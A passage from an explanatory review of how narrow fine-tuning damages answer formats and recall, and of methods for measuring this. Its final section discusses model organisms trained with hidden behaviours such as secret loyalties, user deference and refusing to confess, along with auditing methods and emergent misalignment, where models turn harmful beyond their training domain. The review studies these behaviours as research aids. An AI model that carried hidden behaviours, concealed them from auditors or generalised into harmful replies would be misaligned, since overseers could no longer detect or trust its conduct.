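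The quantity $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the fact-specific parts. Early on, the fact-specific parts favour wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and the shift grows. $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon falls to about zero, because the shared direction can only narrow the answers to the correct half. Once the model has learned the individual facts, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive. The shift then interferes with the new facts as well, so training reduces it and the old facts reappear. Without normalization, the equation becomes $\dot s = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift.

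The timing in the small language model supports this account. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, but always when the model had learned 36 to 44 percent of the new facts. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, which the equations don't explain.

Erosion happens because each old fact also drifts a little towards the answers of new facts with similar keys, separately from the common shift. This drift builds up, and nothing in the equations reverses it. In the simple model, wrong answers about A matched the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as they matched that of a randomly chosen new fact.

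#### Interventions that restore recall

To test whether the common shift caused the collapse, Palit and colleagues averaged the changes that fine-tuning made to the answer scores across A's facts about each attribute. When they subtracted this average from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. The average contains no information about which city belongs to which person, so the recovered answers must have come from the model. When they kept only the average change, they got a shallower collapse and a recovery.

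In the simple model, undoing the part of the weight change that acted on the shared component of the keys raised recall at the lowest point from 17 to 100 percent. Blocking that part at every training step prevented the temporary collapse altogether. But the lasting erosion continued, so recall after 5,000 steps was 45 percent, compared with 51 percent in ordinary training.

They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model with about a billion parameters, on 422 real facts, of which it initially recalled 87 percent. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned attributes or on real products whose manufacturers it couldn't name. At several points during fine-tuning, they removed the largest direction of change from each of 112 weight matrices and tested the edited model. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

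| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit brought back most of the missing old facts but removed many of the new ones. It probably did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. In the product run, when both models recalled 34 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old ones and the ordinary model only 73 percent.

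Without the edit, recall of the old facts partly recovered during training on invented people but kept declining during training on products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to what the new subjects have in common. A product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, so they argue that the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. The two kinds of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pre-trained model.

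### Applying the mechanism to formats

Palit and colleagues studied facts, so applying their findings to answer formats is an inference. The three conditions have plausible counterparts in narrow fine-tuning: the prompts often share a template or style, the replies share a form, and current language models normalize their hidden states. If the same mechanism applies, training on the household-money texts would raise the probability of opening with advice for all prompts at once. The opening "Answer:" would become less likely than those openings, just as A's answers became less likely than B's, while the model's ranking of the four letters would stay mostly the same. Prefilling "Answer:" and comparing the probabilities of the letters would test this.

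One of their observations resembles a format effect. In the first 25 to 30 steps of fine-tuning, OLMo's recall of the old facts rose from 87 to about 93 percent, although none of those facts appeared in the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model had missed 54 facts. For 47 of them, it already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers but gave a higher probability to words that weren't answers. Every fact that became correct was one of these 47. The training documents always put an answer immediately after the relation, so fine-tuning had made answers in general more likely without changing which answer ranked first.

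A format lost through narrow fine-tuning may be less likely to return on its own than lost recall of facts. In the experiments on facts, recall recovered when the new examples had nothing useful left in common. A uniform style helps predict words throughout every training reply, so it is more like the product data, where recall never recovered. This would also fit the true-or-false experiment, in which the training form still dominated after hundreds of steps. But the equations describe single answers to factual questions, and Palit and colleagues expect weaker recovery on real data than in their deliberately extreme model.

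### An unfamiliar style of reasoning

A model can keep its answer format and still lose performance that it could regain. In experiments from 2026, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune several models on another model's replies to general chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up, but some models did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, and their scores fell more on the harder questions. Removing the simple maths problems from the training data made no difference.

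The researchers think the models had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used badly. The quality of the other model's replies doesn't fully explain the losses, because Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from stronger models. Shi and colleagues' models lost 45 points on IFEval, but they had been trained on very short answers. Training on ordinary chat replies may better preserve the visible answer format while still changing how a model reaches the answer.

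To check whether training had damaged reasoning everywhere, the researchers trained models on an equal mix of two kinds of example, tagged mode A or mode B in the system prompt. Maths performance fell in mode B, but the same weights performed as well as before in mode A. Training had therefore tied the harmful habits to a context, as in the template experiment of Yun and colleagues.

A small amount of further training on chat replies that the model had written before fine-tuning usually restored most of the lost performance, even though the replies had nothing to do with the maths tests. Prefilling the model's answers with opening words from the original model also helped. Openings from the original Qwen model helped the retrained Qwen model much faster than they helped Llama models. If the openings had mainly supplied parts of the solution, the Llama models should have benefited about as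 much.

Recovery wasn't always complete. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, Qwen models regained all their performance after training on their own earlier replies, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not. That model also did worse in both modes of the two-mode experiment. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, helped in only some cases.

The researchers also allowed a model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

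$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose fine-tuning reduces $p$ from 50 to 5 percent. The chance of success then falls by 45 percentage points with one attempt but by only about 4 points with 64. The effect of lower reliability should therefore almost disappear with many attempts, while a problem the model can no longer solve would stay unsolved. In the experiment, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Some solutions had become either very rare or impossible, and 64 attempts can't distinguish the two.

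### When restoring the format doesn't help

Uzunoglu and colleagues provide a counterexample, in which a change of format explains almost none of the difference in scores. They fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology, with eight short documents before each question. In one version, all the documents supported the correct answer, and in another, they came from an unrelated subject. The models trained with relevant documents later scored lower on questions without documents than the models trained with unrelated ones.

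These models had never trained on a question without documents, so the missing documents could have made the prompt unfamiliar. To check, Uzunoglu and colleagues put eight irrelevant documents before each test question, which restored the layout of the training prompts without helping with the answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model size | Original model, no documents | Trained with irrelevant documents, tested with none | Trained with relevant documents, tested with none | Trained with irrelevant documents, tested with irrelevant ones | Trained with relevant documents, tested with irrelevant ones |
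|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23.4 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| 1.7B | 39.7 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 37.2 |
| 4B | 50.0 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| 8B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 55.4 |
| 14B | 63.5 | 64.7 | 58.4 | 65.7 | 58.2 |

Restoring the layout changed the accuracy of the models trained with relevant documents by no more than 0.5 points, and they still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points below the other version. Unreadable replies probably don't explain this gap, because the same models scored between 74 and 90 percent when the documents supported the correct answer.

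Models trained with four relevant and four irrelevant documents still scored about 3 points below those trained with irrelevant documents alone, so unfamiliarity with irrelevant text is unlikely to explain that gap. Irrelevant documents might still have confused models trained only on relevant ones.

Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that a model has less need to store knowledge in its weights when the training documents contain it. In line with this, the models trained with relevant documents attended more to the documents at test time and were more easily misled by false ones.

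The comparison with the original models complicates this explanation. At 0.6B and 4B, the models trained with relevant documents scored within a point of the original, so nearly all of the gap exists because only the other version improved. Repairing the format can't recover knowledge that a model never gained. At 14B, however, accuracy without documents fell 5.1 points below the original, and at 1.7B and 8B it fell 2 to 3 points. Those models may have lost some knowledge, or they may have learned to depend on documents in a way that irrelevant text doesn't undo. Briefly retraining them on unrelated questions without documents would be a better test, because it could reverse that dependence without teaching the missing answers.

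## Measuring format failure

A test score can fall because fewer replies contain a readable answer or because fewer of the readable answers are right. An evaluator can separate these by recording the parse rate, the share of replies from which the parser can extract an answer. If $P$ is the parse rate and $A$ is the accuracy among parsed replies, then

$$\text{score} = P \times A$$

Suppose the household-money model has these results on a multiple-choice test before and after fine-tuning. The numbers are invented.

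| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | 98% | 60% |
| Accuracy among parsed replies | 70% | 69% |
| Score | 68.6% | 41.4% |

The score falls by 27.2 points. With subscript 0 for before and 1 for after, the fall splits into two parts:

$$S_0 - S_1 = (P_0 - P_1)A_0 + P_1(A_0 - A_1)$$

Unreadable replies account for 0.38 × 0.70, or 26.6 points, and wrong answers account for 0.60 × 0.01, or 0.6 points. Counting the change in accuracy first shifts the split slightly, to 26.2 and 1.0 points.

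Shi and colleagues report their BIG-Bench Hard results in enough detail for the same calculation. Full fine-tuning on short answers cut the score from 71.2 to 35.2 percent. Unreadable replies account for 29.2 points of that 36-point fall, and lower accuracy among readable replies accounts for the other 6.8. With LoRA, the score fell by 7.0 points, of which unreadable replies account for 4.3.

### Which answers stay readable

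The calculation can understate a loss of knowledge, because the readable replies may be to easier questions. Suppose the original household-money model had scored 80 percent on the questions that the fine-tuned model still answers readably. The fine-tuned model's 69 percent would then be a drop of 11 points, not 1. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the two models only on questions that both answered readably.

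That comparison leaves out the other questions. In the example, 40 percent of the replies are unreadable, and any share of them could contain the right answer in another form. The true share of right answers could therefore be anywhere from 41.4 to 81.4 percent.

A more lenient parser can narrow this range. Some evaluators use a judge, a second model that compares each reply with the correct answer. A judge would probably accept "Pay off the card before doing anything else." If the strict score were 41 percent and the judged score 66 percent, about 25 percent of the replies would be correct but in the wrong format. The evaluator should report both scores, because a judge that accepts any format can't detect format failures on its own.

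*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with conventional scoring across seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. Among the four open models, switching to a judge also raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

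For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method in Hua and colleagues' comparison used the probabilities of the options instead of parsing a reply, while the judge marked written replies. The improvement could therefore come from letting the models write as well as from lenient marking. On MATH, both methods marked written answers, and a parser that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. A well-designed parser may be enough when the possible answers have a regular form.

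Human annotators marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, and they mostly agreed with the judge. Their marks also show that individual answers can change between templates even when the average stays stable. For 73 percent of the questions, the replies were either all correct or all incorrect, but this was true for only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

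Option probabilities are still a useful check because they don't depend on a readable reply. But Gemma-2 scored as low as 25 percent by this method, the same as random guessing on four options, so relying on a single template can be misleading. A model may give most of its probability to a word such as "The" and very little to the option letters, and the ranking of the letters may then be a poor guide to what it would have written.

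Another check is to ask the same questions in a second form, as with the models that reasoned in Greek. For example, the prompt can request the text of the option instead of its letter. Poor results in both forms are hard to interpret because the model may have lost both formats.

Evaluators can also give the original and fine-tuned models the same short training in the test format before testing them. Like recovery tests, this auxiliary training uses examples from unrelated subjects, but its purpose is to compare the models on equal terms, even when the original also struggled with the format. The resulting scores estimate what the models can do after adapting to the test. Evaluators should report them alongside the scores without this training, which are closer to what a user would see.

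### When the parser misleads

In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued pre-training a model on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.3 to 25.1 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. The obvious explanation was that the model had become worse at reasoning.

Li and colleagues then examined the replies to 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The model's extracted answer now began with the correct one more often than before, but the model usually kept writing. The scorer required an exact match, so it marked correct answers wrong when extra text followed them. About 60 percent of the additions began with the marker that opened a new web document in the training data.

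The team traced the problem to the training code, which masked the loss on the end-of-text token after each document, so the model was not trained to predict where to stop. These tokens made up only 0.1 percent of the data. The researchers repeated the training with the same data and settings but restored the loss on that token.

| Replies to the 5,545 questions | Before further training | End-of-text loss masked | End-of-text loss restored |
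|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text begins with the correct answer | 50.4% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Share of those that the scorer accepted | 99.8% | 37.3% | 99.7% |
| Score | 50.3% | 25.9% | 69.1% |

The score in each column is the product of the two rows above it, so the formula for splitting a fall applies here too. With the loss masked, the lower acceptance rate lowered the score by 31.5 points, while the greater number of correct openings raised it by 7.0. Together, these changes account for the observed fall of 24.4 points, allowing for rounding.

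A correct opening doesn't always mean a correct answer. In one published example, the right option was (A) and the model concluded "(A) and (B)", which passes a check of the opening alone. The retrained model is better evidence because it began with the correct answer just as often, and the scorer accepted nearly all of those replies. Few of the correct openings can therefore have depended on hedges like this one.

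A parse rate that counted every non-empty extract would not have shown this failure, because the filter still extracted text from these replies. The median extract was 96 characters long, compared with 3 before the further training. Evaluators should count a reply as parsed only if the extract is one of the permitted answers, and should also check the length of the extracts.

A rising score can hide the same problem. With the loss masked, the model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 28.0 to 32.3 percent, which gave no reason for concern. With the loss restored, it reached 42.1 percent. Li and colleagues trained on a broad mixture rather than a narrow dataset, so their results are weak evidence of how often narrow fine-tuning causes such failures.

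Kojic and colleagues were similarly cautious about the affected benchmark scores after finding that their coding model was writing more questions instead of answering. The format problem persisted throughout training on long inputs and lowered the model's overall long-context scores. They still used those scores to compare three training methods, which reached 0.64, 0.52 and 0.33 on inputs of 64,000 tokens, but warned against reading them as absolute measures of ability. Even the ranking is reliable only if the format problem affected all three methods about equally.

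Some replies cannot be parsed because the model never reaches its answer. Kojic and colleagues found that two small Qwen reasoning models kept reasoning indefinitely on some prompts and, without a limit, scored near zero on benchmarks. They therefore forced every reasoning model to stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens, a limit they call "generous but arbitrary". Evaluators comparing parse rates before and after fine-tuning should use the same limit for both and separately count the replies that reach it.

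### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval, the instruction-following test that Shi and colleagues used, has a standard way to measure how much of a failure comes from text around the answer. A program checks requirements such as a minimum number of words, a banned comma or valid JSON. Under strict scoring, it checks the reply as written. Under loose scoring, it also checks versions with the first line, the last line or the asterisks for bold or italic text removed, alone and in combination. The reply passes if any version meets the requirement.

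For example, a reply that opens with the line "Sure, here is the JSON:" followed by valid JSON fails the strict check but passes the loose one. If fine-tuning lowers the strict score but not the loose score, the model has probably only added an introduction, a closing remark or some formatting. If both scores fall, the problem extends further into the reply. The credit-card advice would fail both checks, because deleting lines from a paragraph can't produce "Answer: B". Loose scoring would also fail to remove any of the long additions found by Li and colleagues that ran over several lines.

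Loose scoring can count real failures as passes. If a prompt bans commas and the reply's only comma is in the first line, the reply passes once loose scoring deletes that line. The gap between strict and loose scores is therefore only an estimate of the number of superficial failures.

IFEval prompts may contain several requirements, so an evaluator can report either the share of requirements met or the share of prompts with every requirement met. If a model meets each of three requirements 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all three on only 51 percent of prompts. A small loss of reliability can therefore look large when evaluators give no partial credit.

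### Spread across templates

A format failure may appear under one prompt template and not another, so a test with a single template can miss it or exaggerate it. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, proposed reporting the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores across equivalent templates:

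$$\text{spread} = \max_i S_i - \min_i S_i$$

The FormatSpread method generates templates with the same wording but different capitalization, spacing, separators and option labels. Testing every template on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread tests small batches and uses the results so far to choose the next template. It uses half its testing budget to look for the best template and half to look for the worst.

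The median spread in accuracy across templates was 7.5 points over 53 tasks with ten templates each. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. On one task, adding a colon after the words "passage" and "answer" raised a model's accuracy from 33 to 61 percent. Differences between templates persisted with larger models, instruction tuning and additional worked examples.

Part of the spread in accuracy came from replies that contained no valid option. Sclar and colleagues found that a template's accuracy correlated with how readily the model gave any valid option under it, at about 0.96 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.64 to 0.66 for LLaMA-2-13B. Accuracy still varied between templates when the researchers ranked the valid options by probability, so replies without a valid option can't explain all of the spread.

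In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured the spreads in accuracy and parse rate separately. Mehta gave four chat models questions from seven benchmarks, using five templates that each asked for a different form of answer, such as plain text, JSON or an answer between markers. The table shows the average spreads in percentage points.

| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in parse rate |
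|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The worst case was Phi-4 with the JSON template. The instructions banned Markdown, but 85 percent of its replies began with the Markdown symbols that open a code block. Only 2.8 percent of its replies were readable and 0.7 percent were correct. None of the four models had been narrowly fine-tuned for the study.

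Mehta also fitted a regression across all 140 combinations of model, benchmark and template, and found that a 10-point increase in parse rate went with an 8.2-point increase in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unreadable replies count as wrong, so accuracy depends on the parse rate by definition. The slope is about what we would expect if roughly four in five readable answers were right.

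The 24-token limit on replies may have widened the spreads. One template asked for reasoning followed by an answer, which is hard to fit into so few tokens, so some unreadable replies could have been truncated.

The spread also includes sampling noise. Suppose five templates all have a true accuracy of 70 percent and the evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is about 3.2 points, and the best score will exceed the worst by about 7.5 points on average. Using the same questions for every template reduces this noise. Adding more templates increases the expected gap, so spreads are comparable only when they come from the same number of templates and questions.

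Choosing one good template in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the best template often differs between models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models had the same best template on only about 30 percent of datasets and the same worst template on about 43 percent. Sclar and colleagues estimated that when LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differ by at least 2 points, there is a 14 percent chance that changing the template would reverse their ranking. Similarly, a template that works well for the original model may work poorly for its fine-tuned version.

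*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses five templates, with differences as small as "A." versus "A)", and measures how much each change alters the interactions inside the model among the words of the question and options. This could reveal a change in processing that leaves the answer the same, but it doesn't measure whether the reply is readable.

The most informative test of a fine-tuned model compares its results with the original model's on each template. If the best template still gives the old score while others produce many unreadable replies, the model has kept the ability but has become harder to prompt. If accuracy among readable replies drops on every template, a loss of ability becomes more likely.

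### Correcting for guessing

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses, which can make a loss of knowledge look smaller than it is. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is $A = k + (1-k)/m$, so

$$k = \frac{A - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70 to 40 percent, $k$ falls from 60 to 20 percent, so the model appears to have lost two thirds of its knowledge even though it kept more than half of its score.

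The correction can mislead when replies are unreadable, because an unreadable reply scores zero instead of the 25 percent expected from a guess. In the opening example, the raw scores of 68.6 and 41.4 percent would give $k$ values of 58 and 22 percent, as if the model had lost more than 60 percent of its knowledge. Applying the formula only to parsed replies gives 60 and 59 percent. A score well below the guessing level is a sign of format failure, as when the mT5 model scored zero on a test with two possible answers.

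A related correction applies when evaluators count forgetting question by question. Let $F$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. Even a model that forgets nothing will have some of these, because a lucky guess can become an unlucky one. If $A_0$ is the accuracy before fine-tuning, the simple guessing model gives

$$F_{\text{adjusted}} = F - \frac{1 - A_0}{m}$$

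If a model answers 70 percent of four-option questions correctly, 7.5 percent of the questions would switch from right to wrong by chance. If the evaluator observed that 12 percent switched, the estimate of real forgetting would be 4.5 percent.

This version assumes that the model guesses afresh each time and learns no new answers between the tests. A model that always picks A when unsure makes the same guess in both tests, so the formula subtracts too much. The evaluator should also leave out questions with an unreadable reply in either test, or a lost format will count as forgetting.

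### Tracking ability and execution separately

The measures so far diagnose one test at a time. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, designed a wider set of tests for changes after fine-tuning, drawing on 28 existing benchmarks. They sorted the measures into three groups:

- **Can:** what a model is able to do when prompted well, such as recalling facts and solving problems.
- **Will:** what it does by default, such as how long its replies are and whether it refuses a request.
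- **How:** how reliably it executes instructions, including required formats, the use of tools and commitments from earlier turns.

Scoring knowledge and format separately keeps much of the format problem out of the knowledge scores. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluation program first looks for an option letter. If the reply doesn't have the expected form, a judge checks whether it matches the correct answer. To measure format, Thede and colleagues rewrote questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to require JSON with specified fields. The format score is the share of replies that are valid JSON and contain all the required fields, whether or not the answer is right.

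The tests covered seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. Instruction fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half from law or medicine and half general. The table shows the average change for each family, relative to the original models, after training on the legal mixture.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid structured output | −9.2% | Between −1% and −5% | Between −1% and −5% |
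| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Length and detail of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Knowledge, mathematics and coding | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If 95 percent of a Llama model's replies had been valid before, a 9.2 percent fall would leave about 86 percent valid. The smaller of the two Llama models accounted for most of the fall in Llama's format score.

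The results for Gemma show why one measure can't replace another. Its replies became much shorter and its knowledge and skills declined, but it still produced valid JSON nearly as often as before. Llama's formatting declined more than its knowledge and skills. An average over all the tests would hide these differences.

Preference training had a milder effect. The method, direct preference optimization, trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt while discouraging large departures from the original model. With matched amounts of data and learning rates, it lowered the scores by 2.7 percent on average, compared with 12.7 percent for instruction fine-tuning. When Thede and colleagues applied it after instruction fine-tuning, Llama's decline in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 percent. They also tested ways to limit the damage, but most of these reduced the gains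 from training too.

In a smaller trial with three models, reinforcement learning caused about the same average decline as preference training, but the Llama model had larger losses in following instructions and producing valid formats. A training method can therefore cause little decline overall and still damage a model's ability to follow a required format.

*CapTrack* found far smaller losses in valid formatting and instruction following than the collapse seen after training on a single task. More than 99 percent of mT5's translations became "True" or "False", and full fine-tuning on short answers cut the parse rate of Shi and colleagues' models by 41 percent in relative terms. The training in *CapTrack* was much gentler, with half of the data general, a single pass over the data, and a low learning rate. Its results are a better guide to careful training on a varied mixture than to training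 on a small, uniform dataset.

### Crossing training form with test form

None of these measures can show by itself whether missing context caused a format failure. Finding out requires training one copy of a model with conversational context and another without it, then testing each copy both with context and on bare prompts. The parse rates below are invented.

| | Test with context | Bare test |
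|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 97% |
| Trained with context | 70% | 92% |
| Trained without context | 85% | 60% |

The top row is the baseline, which shows how hard the format was for the original model.

The copy trained with context often breaks the required format when that context is present, but mostly follows the format on bare prompts. This suggests that the new habit stays mostly tied to the context. An equal drop in parse rate on both tests would have meant that the habit had spread beyond it.

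When both the training data and the test lacked context, the fine-tuned copy scored 60 percent, far below the original model's 97. Missing context, uniform answers, or both could explain that drop. The copy trained with context learned the same answers and scored 92 percent on the same bare test, so leaving context out of training lowered the score by 32 points.

The remaining result, a parse rate of 85 percent, shows how far the habit spreads into ordinary conversation. The rate is higher than the 60 percent on bare prompts, so the missing context seems to have become part of the cue. If both rates had been 60 percent, the habit would have spread equally to both kinds of prompt.

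To measure how much the effect of training context depends on the test, the evaluator can compare the two columns. Let the first subscript stand for the training form and the second for the test form, with $c$ for context and $b$ for bare:

$$D = (P_{cb} - P_{bb}) - (P_{cc} - P_{bc})$$

In the example, $D$ is 32 − (−15), or 47 points. If leaving out context hurt the model's format-following equally everywhere, $D$ would be zero. The evaluator should also compare accuracy among parsed replies in the same way, to see whether the training form affected knowledge or reasoning too.

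The two copies need the same number of training steps, and the loss should cover only the replies. Otherwise, added context could change the result by giving the model more ordinary text to predict, as may have happened with the Wikipedia adapters. A third copy trained with irrelevant context would help distinguish the effect of meaningful context from that of extra text. The test must also require a different form of answer from the training replies, since a model could do well on a test in the same form out of habit. Repeating each training run would show how much the results vary by chance.

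Published experiments cover only part of this grid. Yun and colleagues didn't use the template when testing the model trained on bare instructions. Lyu and colleagues combined five templates across training and testing but didn't test a new form of answer. Neither study separated unreadable replies from wrong ones.

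## Effects on research into model behaviour and character

Researchers have to infer a model's values or character largely from its replies. Narrow fine-tuning makes this harder because it can change the replies without changing the values. Suppose a researcher asks the household-money model, "Is it better to tell a friend a painful truth or to spare their feelings? Reply A or B." The model writes, "Tell them early, because problems grow while people avoid them." The fine-tuning may have given the model a preference for honesty. Or the model may be copying a habit from its training texts, which all open with advice, or producing a loosely related sentence because it no longer handles such questions well.

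Losing the required answer format matters most for model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted trait so they can study it. Their training data is often narrow by design.

### Damage in existing model organisms

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal note on two to three weeks of work, covers three families of model organisms. One family plays characters, such as a poetic or a loving one, another has hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, and the third was trained on narrowly harmful data.

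Many of the models kept most of their MMLU score but did considerably worse on IFEval. Almost all also lost preference coherence, a measure of how well a model's choices fit a single set of preferences. No model scored close to its original version across all the tests.

Format damage could also affect tests of preference coherence, in which a model typically chooses between pairs of outcomes. A model that often failed to name an option, or that favoured whichever option was labelled A, would appear to have inconsistent preferences. Researchers can check for both problems by counting unreadable choices and swapping the order of the options.

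Some of the most striking failures occurred in models built to test methods of finding hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The team also released versions of Qwen 3 14B, which normally reasons in a marked block before it answers.

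One of these Qwen models had learned to defer to users. It used its thinking block correctly only 56 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the original model. It sometimes filled the block with stray tokens or left out the tags. The model still seemed to reason effectively when Arcadia Alignment forced it to open a thinking block, so it could probably still reason there and had only become less likely to use the block properly.

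An *AuditBench* developer replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat template with no thinking tags. The developer thought this probably explained the failure and noted that the main results came from the Llama models. If so, the cause was a mismatch between the training and test templates, not the hidden behaviour. Another commenter reported that full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on replies with empty reasoning blocks had destroyed its ability to reason, while results with LoRA varied between runs. Training a Qwen model on the same behaviour with its original template would test the developer's explanation.

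The missing tags don't obviously explain why some models leaked their training text. Arcadia Alignment omitted the system prompt that tells the model it is PRISM-4 and collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen models trained on documents. In 15.2 percent of them, the model mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. Of 300 sampled leaks, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt, which works out to about 6 percent of all completions. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, a model trained to flatter users credited PRISM-4's communication style and habit of personal praise. That answer closely resembles the training documents, but a researcher could mistake it for a view the model holds about itself.

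A critic of the note argued that "fried" overstates the damage, because the drops in MMLU were small and a model trained to be poetic or humorous is likely to follow precise instructions less well. The critic also questioned whether predicting web text, another of the tests, is a useful measure of a chat model's quality. But the critic was surprised that instruction-following dropped in a Llama model trained to be good, and accepted that the loss of preference coherence might be real.

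The objection is convincing for models that are meant to be unusual assistants, but less so when a researcher wants to know how an otherwise normal model would behave with one hidden trait. The critic agreed that overly obvious quirks are a problem for models used to test auditing methods.

*AuditBench* shows how prompt format can affect tests for hidden behaviour. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models found the behaviour in 40 percent of attempts on a group that had learned it from documents and was then trained not to confess. With a tool that sent many varied prompts without chat formatting, it succeeded in 87 percent. The gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations. Removing the role markers may have helped by making the prompts more like the training documents. The variety of prompts clearly helped too, since a simpler version of the tool gave no overall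 benefit. An auditing method that works by getting a model to reproduce training text might fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour in another way.

Methods that examine a model's activations have a similar problem. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI agent with access to the activation differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues compared 54 small model organisms built with seven training techniques in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). The success of the interpretability methods depended strongly on the training technique, and large differences remained after the researchers accounted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour it was trained to have.

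### Data format and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset and extends to subjects outside it. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some researchers attribute this to the model taking on an evil persona.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how much the effect depends on the format of the training data. They rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice. For example, one reply expresses a liking for "out-of-tune recorder solos". In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence.

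Changing the format alone cut the rate of misaligned replies by an average of 52.5 percent. Training data written as advice produced more misalignment than data written as code. The test questions were ordinary open-ended ones, so the advice data resembled them more closely.

The models trained on code data may have had a lower rate of misaligned replies because they learned to misbehave mainly in response to code requests, rather than because the data changed them less. Testing both versions on code requests and ordinary questions would show whether misalignment was less common overall or only less common on ordinary questions. The measure also counted only replies that were both misaligned and coherent, so a model that answered ordinary questions with fragments of code would seem safer than it was.

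A second experiment supports the view that resemblance to the training data matters. Li, Dai and colleagues compared the original model's activations on 822 test prompts with its activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful replies to test prompts that were closer to the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure probably overstates the relation for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the correlation for the original models was only −0.07.

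When the researchers instead told the original models to act evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another, so the instruction didn't have a uniform effect either. But the fine-tuned models all showed a clear negative correlation, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply switched on the same persona for every question.

Format also affected the models' internal signs of misalignment. Earlier researchers had found a "misalignment direction", a difference in activations that seemed nearly the same in models trained on different harmful datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.80 between the directions for bad medical advice and unpopular tastes, but only 0.46 between the directions for the medical advice and its code version.

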